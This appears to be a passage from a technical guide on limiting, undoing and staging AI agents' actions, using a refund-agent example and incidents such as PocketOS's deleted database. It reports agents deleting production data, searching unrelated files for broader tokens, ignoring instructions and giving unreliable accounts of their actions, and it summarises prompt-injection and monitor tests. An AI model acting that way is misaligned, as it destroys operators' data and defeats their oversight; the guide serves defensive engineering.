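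The largest gap for agents is that 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode, where it works in the background and may change things without direct oversight, and only 17% used it daily. The adoption measure has no question about agents, so the results mostly describe people who chat with AI or accept its suggestions as they type. Agents are more common now, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. In a notice last updated in December, DORA (2025) asked readers to wait for the next survey. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen*, written in June 2026 or later, describes the next annual report as still to come.

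Researchers could test the practice more directly by giving the same agent the same tasks and having the harness commit after every step in half of the runs and only at the end in the others. They could then plant a fault in each result and measure how long developers take to find and reverse it, and how much good work they lose.

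## Limiting what an agent can reach

The shop can restore old code from version control, but it can't recall a customer list that an agent has sent to a stranger, so it has to keep the list out of the agent's reach. The shop can apply least privilege by listing what the agent is able to do, sorting those actions by the harm they could cause, and choosing credentials, network rules and confirmations to match.

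### Listing tools and sorting actions

The list should cover everything each tool's credential allows, including actions the tool never takes. The refund agent may have a single tool for issuing refunds, but if its key also works for payouts and account settings, anyone who obtains the key can use those too. A coding agent with a command line has a much longer list, because it can run any program, read any file and use any password that its user account can.

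For each action, the shop then asks whether anyone could undo it and how much a single call could affect.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach of one call | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order named in the task | Not if the data leaks | One customer | Allow |
| Add a note to that order | Yes | One order | Allow |
| Refund up to $50 on that order | Only by charging the customer again | One customer | Allow, up to 20 a day |
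| Refund more than $50 | Only by charging the customer again | One customer | A person confirms |
| Export the customer list | No | Every customer | No access |
| Delete the order database | Only from a backup | Every customer | No access |

The daily cap limits losses from small refunds to $1,000 a day, provided a program outside the agent's control does the counting.

Whether an action can be undone may depend on how the agent performs it. Railway, a hosting company, stores customers' databases on virtual disks called volumes. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that until April 2026, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. A program that sent the same request through Railway's API, its interface for other software, erased the volume at once. The shop therefore has to check every call the agent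 can make. A reply in the Railway support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* points out that deleting a volume is different from erasing the tables inside it, so a delay on deleting volumes may not help if an agent erases the tables.

### A narrow credential for each task

In the trace of the wrong refund, the model requested a refund of payment P377 instead of P310. A narrow credential would have blocked that request. When the task starts, an ordinary program looks up order 4417, finds payment P310, and issues a credential that permits one refund on P310, of at most $8.40, within the next ten minutes. A request to refund P377 then fails, regardless of the prompt or the model's confidence. The program must find the payment itself, because if it took the number from the model, it would issue a credential for the wrong payment.

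If the payment company doesn't offer credentials this narrow, the shop can run a proxy, a small program that holds the real key, compares each request with the task and forwards only the ones that match. The agent never sees the key and so can't leak it. Short-lived credentials also limit the damage from leaks elsewhere, since a credential that ends up in a log is useless ten minutes later.

### Separate environments and network limits

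Many teams test changes in a staging environment, a copy of the live system. The copy needs its own accounts and credentials, because labeling it "staging" doesn't prevent an agent from reaching the live system. If the agent's computer holds no credentials for the live system and has no network route to its database, the agent can't damage that database by mistaking it for the copy.

Blocking all network addresses and then allowing those the task needs is safer than blocking only known dangerous ones, but an agent can still send data out through a permitted address. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a run in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. If the shop's coding agent may send code to a hosting site, a credential that works only for the shop's private repository can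 keep it from publishing to a public one. A rule based on addresses can't do this because both repositories are on the same site.

### Confirmation at the service

Developers can instruct an agent in its prompt to ask before deleting anything, but the model may not follow the instruction. The service that carries out the deletion can enforce the rule by holding the request until a person confirms it somewhere the agent can't reach, such as an app on their phone. Requiring the database's name to be typed is not enough, because an agent can type it. The person should see exactly what the request would delete, and any change to the request should cancel the approval.

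### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client inside the agent's software calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a remote server should check what a client may do:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and names the permissions, called scopes, that the call needs, such as `files:read`.
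2. The client finds out which authorisation server issues tokens for this MCP server, and opens its login page in the user's browser.
3. The user agrees to the request, and the authorisation server issues a token for that one MCP server.
4. The client sends the token with every call. The MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other server.
5. If a later call needs another scope, such as `files:write`, the server refuses and names it, and the client can ask for a new token.

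These rules leave much of least privilege to the people who build each server and client. Authorisation is optional, and the procedure covers only servers that the client reaches over the web. A local server takes its credentials from the settings of the computer it runs on, so the sandbox has to limit its access. Each server also defines its own scopes, and `files:write` might allow both editing one file and deleting all of them. Permissions also accumulate, because a client that needs a new scope requests its old ones again with it. A long session can therefore end with far more access than its last step needs, which is a reason to start each task with a new authorisation.

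The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol also changed how a server can pause a call to request input, such as an answer to "Delete 3 files?" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client collects the answer and repeats the call with the answer attached. The server can't verify whether a person or the model answered, so the agent harness must ensure that a person did. The list of files travels to the client and back as readable text. The server should sign the list, or a faulty client could get approval to delete three files and then have the server delete others.

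This revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. Under the revision, if a response names the authorisation server that sent it, clients must check that this is the server they contacted. The revision also discourages a method that lets unknown clients register themselves automatically.

Many servers fall well short of the standard. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live remote servers. About 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% relied on a fixed key, and 30% used OAuth, the family of standards behind the steps above. Most of the open servers they looked at were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 company records, including customers' names and addresses.

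Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. These servers were under 5% of the total, and all accepted automatic registration, which was involved in the most common flaws. The researchers couldn't reach another 316, which were behind companies' access controls and may well be safer. The study also predates the July revision, so it can't show whether the new rules help.

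### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, and Abdelwahab gives Railway's.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when a credential failed to match.
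2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, and searched for a token that would let it.
3. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account.
4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production database.
5. Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume's backups disappeared from view along with it.

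According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The table shows which controls could have broken the chain.

| Link in the chain | Control that could have broken it |
|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as the fix for a credential problem | A harness that pauses the run after a login error and asks a person |
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox that holds only the task's files, with no long-lived tokens |
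| The token worked for deletions | A token limited to changing domains |
| An agent in staging could change production | Separate accounts, or a proxy that forwards only requests about staging |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | Confirmation by a person, or a delay |
| The backups disappeared too | Backups that this token could not affect |

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the third link. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one project or even one environment, but concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have saved the database anyway, because Abdelwahab doesn't describe any limit on what it can do within its project or environment. PocketOS needed a token limited by operation, since one for managing production domains has to work in production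 and could perhaps still have deleted the production volume.

Cursor's instructions also told the agent not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked, and PocketOS had added safety rules for the project. Neither stopped the request. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is no more reliable than any other account an agent gives of its own actions.

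### How much data PocketOS lost

Crane wrote the long account the day after the deletion. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup but still had what Crane called "significant data gaps". According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane posted on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had been in touch and that "They have recovered the data (thank God!)". Abdelwahab also writes that the customer is back "with all their data".

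Railway therefore did recover the data. Railway says it recovered everything, which Crane neither confirms nor disputes in the later post. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is out of date. It still lists "significant data loss", which matches Crane's first account but not the later post.

The full recovery came too late to prevent harm. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of reservations from the previous three months. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway has since changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its website already did.

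### Replit and other deletions

In the best-known earlier case, from July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which lets customers build software through chat, deleted a founder's production database. It happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. As at PocketOS, the rule existed only as an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. A team can use both Replit's separation, which is meant to put production out of the agent's reach, and Railway's delay, which leaves it within reach but gives the customer two days to notice.

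Other cases from 2026 show parts of the same chain. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the same API call erased another Railway customer's volume. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It isn't clear whether an agent or a person made that call, but the API was dangerous in either case.

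Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. The example is adapted from the company's incident log. In another internal run, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check blocked the commands before they ran.

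Reports like these can show that a chain of events is possible and which controls were missing. Agents searched for other tokens in two unrelated cases, so the behavior at PocketOS is less likely to be a one-off. The reports can't show how often agents delete databases. Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* counts four production wipes in ten months. If agents with access to production completed a million runs in that time, the rate would be one in 250,000; with 100 million runs, it would be one in 25 million. Nobody has published the number of runs, and companies that lose data may not report it. The cases also don't show how many agents worked safely without the same controls, or how often people make the same mistake.

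### How well people review approval requests

Asking a person to approve each action works only if the person notices the dangerous ones. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

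The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

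The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results as it made auto mode the default on several plans. Still, if developers protecting their own systems caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. In the earlier calculation of permanent losses, controls blocked nine of ten harmful attempts. If approval were the only control and worked as it did in this test, 8.6 of the ten would get through, and the expected losses would rise from 0.28 to 2.4.

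By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python script can delete files or send data just as a direct command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

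A team can keep approval useful by asking for it rarely. The shop could let the refund agent look up orders and issue small refunds without asking, and require approval only for large ones. It could also ask people to approve a plan before the work starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests they read plans more carefully. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

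### Automatic approval and its errors

Auto mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision to approve a bad action. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for changes to important live systems.

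The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. At that rate, a run with 100 calls has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. After a false alarm, the agent usually just looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with paid testers because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the flagged sessions may not represent the rest.

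Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on three Claude models and on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has its own automatic reviewer.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with no permission checks | With automatic review |
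|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude results are weak evidence about auto mode, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. Automatic review cut successful attacks in Codex by about two-thirds, which is better evidence that it helps. The observed rate of zero came from only 72 different scenarios, so the true rate could still be as high as 4%. Attackers can also adapt. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into coding runs, and auto mode missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it still missed 7%.

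### What access limits cost

None of these test results show whether the permission checks made agents finish fewer tasks. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but they may have been more productive before adopting it. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration, and gives no figures for their effect on task success.

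In the experiments described earlier, commercial coding agents showed no clear drop in task success when tests were read-only or when running tests was banned. These experiments did not cover credentials or network rules, where an overly strict limit could block a task completely.

The shop can measure how much narrow credentials reduce the agent's ability to complete its tasks. It runs the 100 refund tasks with broad access and again with the narrow credentials, then reads the trace of every refund that failed only in the second run. Some of these will have failed because the agent needs a permission the shop forgot to grant. The shop then adds tasks that give the agent a chance to exceed its permissions, for example by leaving a powerful token in a file, and counts how many forbidden actions the agent attempts and how many succeed. The token should work only in the test environment.

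Suppose staff still have to handle two extra refunds in every 100 because of the narrow credentials, at $4 each. Over 10,000 runs, that costs $800. If the credentials prevent 90% of permanent losses, as in the earlier calculation, the expected number falls from 2.8 to 0.28. The credentials are worth the $800 if the average permanent loss would cost the shop more than about $320.

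## Undoing what an agent has done

A narrow credential limits an agent to its task, but the agent can still do the task wrongly. Its operator then has up to four ways to recover: resume an interrupted run from a checkpoint, roll files or a database back to an earlier state, retry a failed step without repeating its effect, or compensate for an effect outside the operator's own systems. No single method repairs everything, so operators of agents that act on the outside world usually need more than one.

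### A crash between a charge and its record

Suppose the shop also sells printed calendars, and an agent handles the orders. In one run, the agent edits a layout file, adds a row for order 5120 to the database, emails the customer a confirmation and charges their card $30. The harness saves a checkpoint after each step, but it crashes just after the payment company takes the money, before it can save the result. Its last checkpoint therefore shows an order that still needs a charge.

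| Method | Layout file | Order row | Email | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume from the last checkpoint | Stays edited | Stays | Stays sent | The agent charges the card again, for $60 in total |
| Roll back the files and database | Returns to the earlier version | Disappears | Stays sent | Stays, with no order to match it |
| Retry the charge safely | Stays edited | Stays | Stays sent | One charge of $30, now on record |
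| Compensate | Needs a separate rollback | Staff mark it as cancelled | A second email corrects the first | The shop refunds $30 |

Restarting the whole run would be worse than any of these, because the customer could get a second order, email and charge.

To retry safely, the harness attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that marks repeated requests as the same one. If the payment company receives a key it has already seen, it returns the first result and doesn't charge again. The harness should build the key from something that stays the same, such as the order number and the step, because a new random key for each attempt would lead to a new charge. It should save the key before the first attempt. If a service doesn't accept keys, the harness should check whether the charge went through before trying again.

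After a restore, a model may not repeat its request exactly. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging irreversible tool calls and having a second model compare each new call with the log. If the amount and recipient are the same, the system returns the recorded response without acting again. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call unless the run explicitly starts a new branch. In the calendar run, the harness crashed before recording a response, so that run would still need the key.

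A restore can also bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used, a risk that *Resume Means Resume* (2026) calls "Authority Resurrection". The service that accepts approvals should therefore keep its own list of used ones.

Compensation rarely reverses every effect of an action, since a refund may take days and the customer has already read the first email. The shop could avoid the false confirmation by sending the email only after the harness has recorded the charge.

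Rolling back a whole database is a poor way to fix one old mistake. If a shop takes 200 orders a day and notices a wrong row after three days, restoring a backup from before the mistake would lose about 600 good orders. Staff should correct the single row, using the agent's trace to find its earlier value.

### Checkpoints that don't survive a restart

Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can save a checkpoint every three turns and restore the latest one when it retries a crashed run. This works only if the checkpoint survives the crash. Many agents run in containers, which hosting software routinely stops, restarts and replaces. A restart clears the container's memory and a replacement also discards its files, so only checkpoints stored outside the container survive both.

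*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source systems that use LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, and include files for running them in containers. Of the 265 that need to remember something between requests, 37% would lose it in a restart and 42% would lose it if the container were replaced. Some of these systems had a permanent database but kept the agent's state in memory. Of the 56 systems that pause for a person's input, 23 would lose the paused run in a restart, so an approval could arrive for a run that no longer exists.

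These figures come from reading code. To check them, Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and interrupted them. Fourteen of the 16 predicted failures happened, and safeguards in the container image that the repository didn't show prevented the other two. All seven predictions of success that could be scored were correct. The code readings therefore seem reliable. However, the percentages describe public projects with at least ten stars on GitHub, and companies may configure their live systems more carefully.

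Saving an agent's state is also not enough to ensure that its work gets finished. Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 could not resume an interrupted run. In the tests, runs that did resume repeated the interrupted step, including its call to the model. A resumed agent therefore needs checkpoints and also idempotency keys, which prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice.

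Developers fixed only part of the problem in about a third of the 122 repairs that the researchers found. For example, Docker, a common tool for running containers, gives a program ten seconds to stop before killing it. Of the 13 repairs meant to let agents finish their work before a shutdown, 11 kept this limit.

### Restoring files and running programs together

A coding agent's state includes installed packages and running programs as well as its conversation and files. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) crashed agents once per task and measured how many tasks still succeeded. On command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation worked for 8–13%, and restoring the files as well worked for 28–42%. The Crab system, which also restores running programs, recovered every task.

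An agent can make a partial restore worse. In a smaller pilot of 50 tasks, Wu and colleagues restored the conversation and files, then either replayed the agent's recorded actions or let a live model continue. Replay succeeded on 48% of tasks and the live model on 34%. The live model sometimes detected that something was missing and tried to repair it, which changed the environment further.

Crab reduces the overhead of checkpointing by monitoring what each turn changes in the operating system. More than 75% of turns changed nothing that a later restore would need, so Crab skips checkpoints for those turns and saves the others while the agent waits for the model. Even with a crash, tasks took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted runs without checkpoints. Saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine.

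*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Rolling back takes an average of 1.86 milliseconds, compared with 425 for E2B and 644 for CubeSandbox, two existing sandbox systems. Creating a checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, and this happens while the agent is waiting for the model. The speed matters for an agent that tries many solutions and backtracks after each failure. In that kind of search, saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time with the older systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox. The difference would not be noticeable to a team that rolls back an agent's work once a week.

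Undoing an agent's work with Git alone can leave many of its effects in place. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared their system with three ways of undoing work in Git, using 15 trials of five scripted failures.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median file differences left | Trials where work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
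| Git reset | 12.3 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods ignored files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding Git's "clean" command deleted those files but didn't restore a changed file permission. It would also delete untracked work that a developer wanted to keep. Cordon does more preparation, so running the failed step, rolling back and checking the result took 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for the Git methods.

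### Holding effects back until the task is complete

Cordon and Atomix are transactional systems, which group an agent's changes and either make them all permanent or discard as many as they can. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies each effect by whether it can be reversed and whether it can be delayed. In the calendar run, Atomix could hold the file edit until the end, add the order row at once with instructions for removing it, and charge the card with an idempotency key. It would tell the agent that the email was queued. If every step succeeded, Atomix would apply the edit and send the email. If the charge failed, it would discard the edit and the email and remove the row.

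The researchers tested Atomix by causing faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. Many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026). One of the five kinds of fault they injected was a failure after a tool has acted but before its result arrives, like the crash in the calendar run. In the harshest test, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, so a run with ten calls would have a 97% chance of at least one.

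The table compares Atomix with simpler methods that the researchers built for the same tests. The last column comes from a separate test of 500 failed or cancelled runs, none of which should have sent an email.

| Method | Customer service tasks completed cleanly | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 of 500 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 53% | 200 of 500 |
| Act at once, compensate after a failure | 0–7% | 400 of 500 |
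| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 0–7% | 0 of 500 |
| Lock resources, log changes and roll back | 0–7% | 0 of 500 |
| No transaction | 0–7% | 500 of 500 |

Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks and checkpoint replay completed 16, which is too close for the first test to show which is better. Only Atomix did well in both columns, but it depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email the wrong label, 300 of 500 unwanted messages went out. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or both don't. If it sends one email and the next fails, nobody can recall the first. It added only microseconds per call, but the prototype runs in a single process and hasn't been tested against the failures of a larger system.

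Cordon also checks the combined effect of a task before releasing anything. For example, it can stop a message that contains a summary of a secret file, even if reading the file and sending messages are both permitted. In 45 risky tasks, an ordinary agent completed every harmful action, checks adapted from existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built these tasks around the risks that Cordon is designed to detect, so the result shows that Cordon works on those risks but gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones. When a person approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. On small sets of ordinary tasks, success rates with and without Cordon were about the same.

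If a message or charge may have gone out before a crash, Cordon resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the case for audit or compensation. The shop could adopt this rule without the rest of the system.

### 128 reports from real use

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence that recovery works outside benchmarks. The study covers 26 coding-agent harnesses, 12 other platforms that run agents over long periods, and 12 research systems, with evidence up to 9 November 2026. For each system, it grades the strongest evidence for each of eight recovery mechanisms. The top grade requires an identifiable user's report of the mechanism in a real run.

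Evidence for 128 combinations of system and mechanism reached the top grade. The reports describe 19 full recoveries, 54 partial recoveries and 45 failures, and the outcome of the other 10 is unclear.

| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rolling back the agent's own changes | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Trace logs | 25 | 7 |
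| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation for outside effects | 0 | none |

Of the other 26 checkpoint reports, 13 describe a partial recovery and 13 a failure. Typically, users had to delete old lock files by hand before a session would resume, or the session came back without its settings. Some rollbacks destroyed good work, as when a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted changes. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, a revert undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

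None of the 25 reports on trace logs describes a failure. In the successful cases, the log contained enough information for a person to find and repair the damage. Logs still can't replace rollback, because a log doesn't restore anything by itself.

No harness or platform offered a way to compensate for an agent's outside actions, such as by refunding a customer. Langflow and Letta cleaned up their own records when a later step failed, but this would not reverse anything the agent had done elsewhere. Developers can write a refund tool themselves, but they can't expect the harness to supply one or to call it when needed.

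### Why 19 in 128 is not a success rate

People report software problems far more often than they report that a feature worked. Of the 128 top grades, 98 are based only on GitHub issues, which users mostly file when something breaks. Suppose resuming works in 99% of 100,000 attempts. If users report one failure in 100 and one success in 100,000, the public record will contain ten failures and about one success. The study also gives each system at most one outcome per mechanism, so a harness that correctly resumes thousands of runs counts the same as one that rarely does so.

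Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, separately graded all 50 systems and agreed on 298 of 400 grades for the mechanisms. Models also settled the disagreements and rechecked the most important grades. Hapuarachchi then compared every final grade and outcome with the evidence, but no second person independently did the same. The line between a partial recovery and a failure therefore depends partly on one person's judgement. The absence of compensation is easier to check, although the search could have missed an obscure feature.

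### From benchmarks to real use

Crab recovered perfectly on a benchmark, while 27 checkpoint reports from users included only one full recovery. These results are compatible because they come from different systems, and because the researchers chose Crab's tasks and caused the crashes, while users mostly wrote about recoveries that had gone wrong. Neither figure can be used to predict how often a shop's own agent would recover.

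Benchmarks also provide conditions that many live systems lack. In the Atomix tests, every tool had a correctly labelled adapter, whereas a live agent may run a script that bypasses the adapters. A benchmark can also check the final state against a known answer, but that check would not detect the loss that the Aider user suffered unless the benchmark's tasks included a person's unfinished work.

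Hapuarachchi found a public report of deployment for only one of the 12 research systems, a general framework, and that report came from its vendor. Harness developers seldom publish measurements of their recovery features. A developer could connect the two kinds of evidence by adding one of the research methods to a widely used harness and counting every attempted recovery, including the uneventful ones.

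### A restore drill

Until someone publishes such counts, the shop has to test its own recovery. The earlier calculation of permanent losses assumed that staff could undo 80% of the harmful actions they noticed in time. If fixing the problems found in a drill raised that share to 95%, expected losses would fall from 0.28 to about 0.15 per 10,000 runs.

The drill should use a copy of the system with a test payment account and email addresses that belong to the shop. The table lists six faults to cause. The first three adapt tests from Mastouri and colleagues, including their five-minute limit.

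| What to break | When | What counts as recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the container | While a run waits for approval | The run continues after approval and takes the action once |
| Delete and recreate the container | Between two messages from a customer | The model still receives the earlier messages |
| Kill the harness | After the payment company takes the money but before the harness saves the result | Within five minutes, the outside records show one order, one charge and one email |
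| Make the payment company's refund service fail | During compensation | The harness retries or alerts a person, and the customer gets one refund |
| Put a wrong value in one order | A day before staff look for it | Staff correct the value and keep all later orders |
| Delete the database | Just before the next backup | Staff restore it within the shop's limits on time and lost data |

Timing matters most for the third fault. If the gap between the charge and its record lasts 50 milliseconds in a one-minute run, a crash at a random moment would fall within it about once in 1,200 attempts. A proxy between the harness and the payment service can create the fault reliably by receiving the result and killing the harness before passing it on. Mastouri and colleagues similarly used a proxy to delay a model's reply by up to 60 seconds so that they could interrupt a run partway through.

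Before each test, staff should confirm that the part they are about to break is working, or they may blame the test for a problem that already existed. They should judge the result by checking the database, the payment company's records and the test mailbox. Saving the trace of a normal run for comparison also helps. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* stores paired traces of normal and faulty runs, though a person still has to compare them.

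Mastouri and colleagues repeated each test three times. Three successes show that recovery can work, but they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The shop should repeat the payment test more often, perhaps 30 times, and rerun the whole drill after any change to the harness or hosting.

For the last fault, staff should first try to delete the backups with every credential that the agent or harness can reach. To avoid what happened at PocketOS, the backups need a separate failure domain, with their own account, credentials that neither the agent nor the harness holds, and a rule that prevents anyone from deleting a recent copy early. A second database that mirrors the live one can't replace these backups, because it would copy the deletion within seconds.

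Staff should then restore the backup to a new machine without using any password or instructions from the deleted system. In a real loss, customers would wait as long as this restore takes. At 200 orders a day, a nightly backup could leave the shop with up to 200 orders to rebuild by hand, and an hourly one with about eight.

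## Releasing in stages and watching live agents

A restore drill tests only the faults that staff thought to cause. Live customers will cause others, so the shop should introduce a new version of its refund agent in stages. The agent can first replay past requests, then process live requests alongside staff without acting on them, then handle a small share of refunds, and finally most or all of them. The table gives one such plan, with illustrative numbers for a shop that gets 50 refund requests a day.

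| | Replay | Shadow run | Small release | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 500 past requests | Live requests that staff also handle | 10% of live requests | 30%, then all |
| Enter when | The version meets the release rule | Replay is complete and the agent's credential can only read | The restore drill has succeeded and someone has tested every alert | The small release is complete |
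| Leave when | Someone has read every result that differs from the original and found no harmful action | The same is true of 300 live requests | After four weeks, at least 75% of refunds are correct and none was harmful | Each share has run for four weeks (monitoring continues) |
| Owner | Lead developer | Head of customer support | Operations manager | Operations manager |
| Stop control | End the test job | Stop copying requests to the agent | Revoke the refund credential | The same, and automatically after any forbidden refund |
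| Return path | Nothing to reverse | Staff decisions already stand | Restore the last good version, and have staff finish interrupted refunds | The same, or go back to 10% |

The owner should be one named person with a deputy, so that everyone knows who decides during an incident. After any change to the manifest, such as a new prompt or model, the version goes back to replay.

In a replay, the new version of the agent gets an old request and the tool results saved during the original run. If it asks for a record that the original run never opened, the replay has no saved result to return. The shop then needs the simulated services from its evaluation harness.

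In a shadow run, staff should decide on each refund before they see the agent's proposal, or they may copy it. When the two decisions differ, another person should check which is right, because staff make mistakes too. The agent can still do harm through read-only actions, such as a web search that includes a customer's details, so it needs the same network limits as in live use.

In the small release, the shop should choose customers at random. If it sends the agent only simple refunds, the results won't carry over to other requests. The release needs a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of runs, because some kinds of request arrive only at the end of the month.

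### What a small release can catch

Harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 500 independent runs and a 95% chance in about 3,000, by the same calculation as for test runs. At five refunds a day, the four weeks in the table give only 140 runs. Reaching 500 would take 100 days, and reaching 3,000 would take about 20 months.

The shop also has to notice a harmful refund when one happens. If it notices only half of them, it needs about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of noticing at least one.

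A small release limits the damage from common faults more than from rare ones. Suppose the shop notices half of all harmful refunds, and takes four days to discover each of those, perhaps through a complaint. On average, the first one it notices will be the second to occur, whatever share of the work the agent handles. A smaller share means fewer additional harmful refunds during the four days before that discovery.

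| Rate of harm | Harmful refunds before the shop can stop the agent: all requests | The same: 10% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 runs | 12 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 2.2 | 2.02 |

The small release prevents nine of the twelve harmful refunds from the common fault, though the shop takes about 12 days to find the fault instead of 5. The smaller release makes almost no difference for the rare fault. Access limits and undo have to contain rare mistakes scattered over time.

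No published study appears to compare releasing agents in stages with releasing them to everyone at once, so the case for staging is based on calculations like this one and on experience with other software.

### What to watch

The shop should check outcomes as well as the agent's activity, because every step in the earlier trace had the status "ok" even though the refund was wrong.

| Signal | Problem it can reveal | What the shop does |
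|---|---|---|
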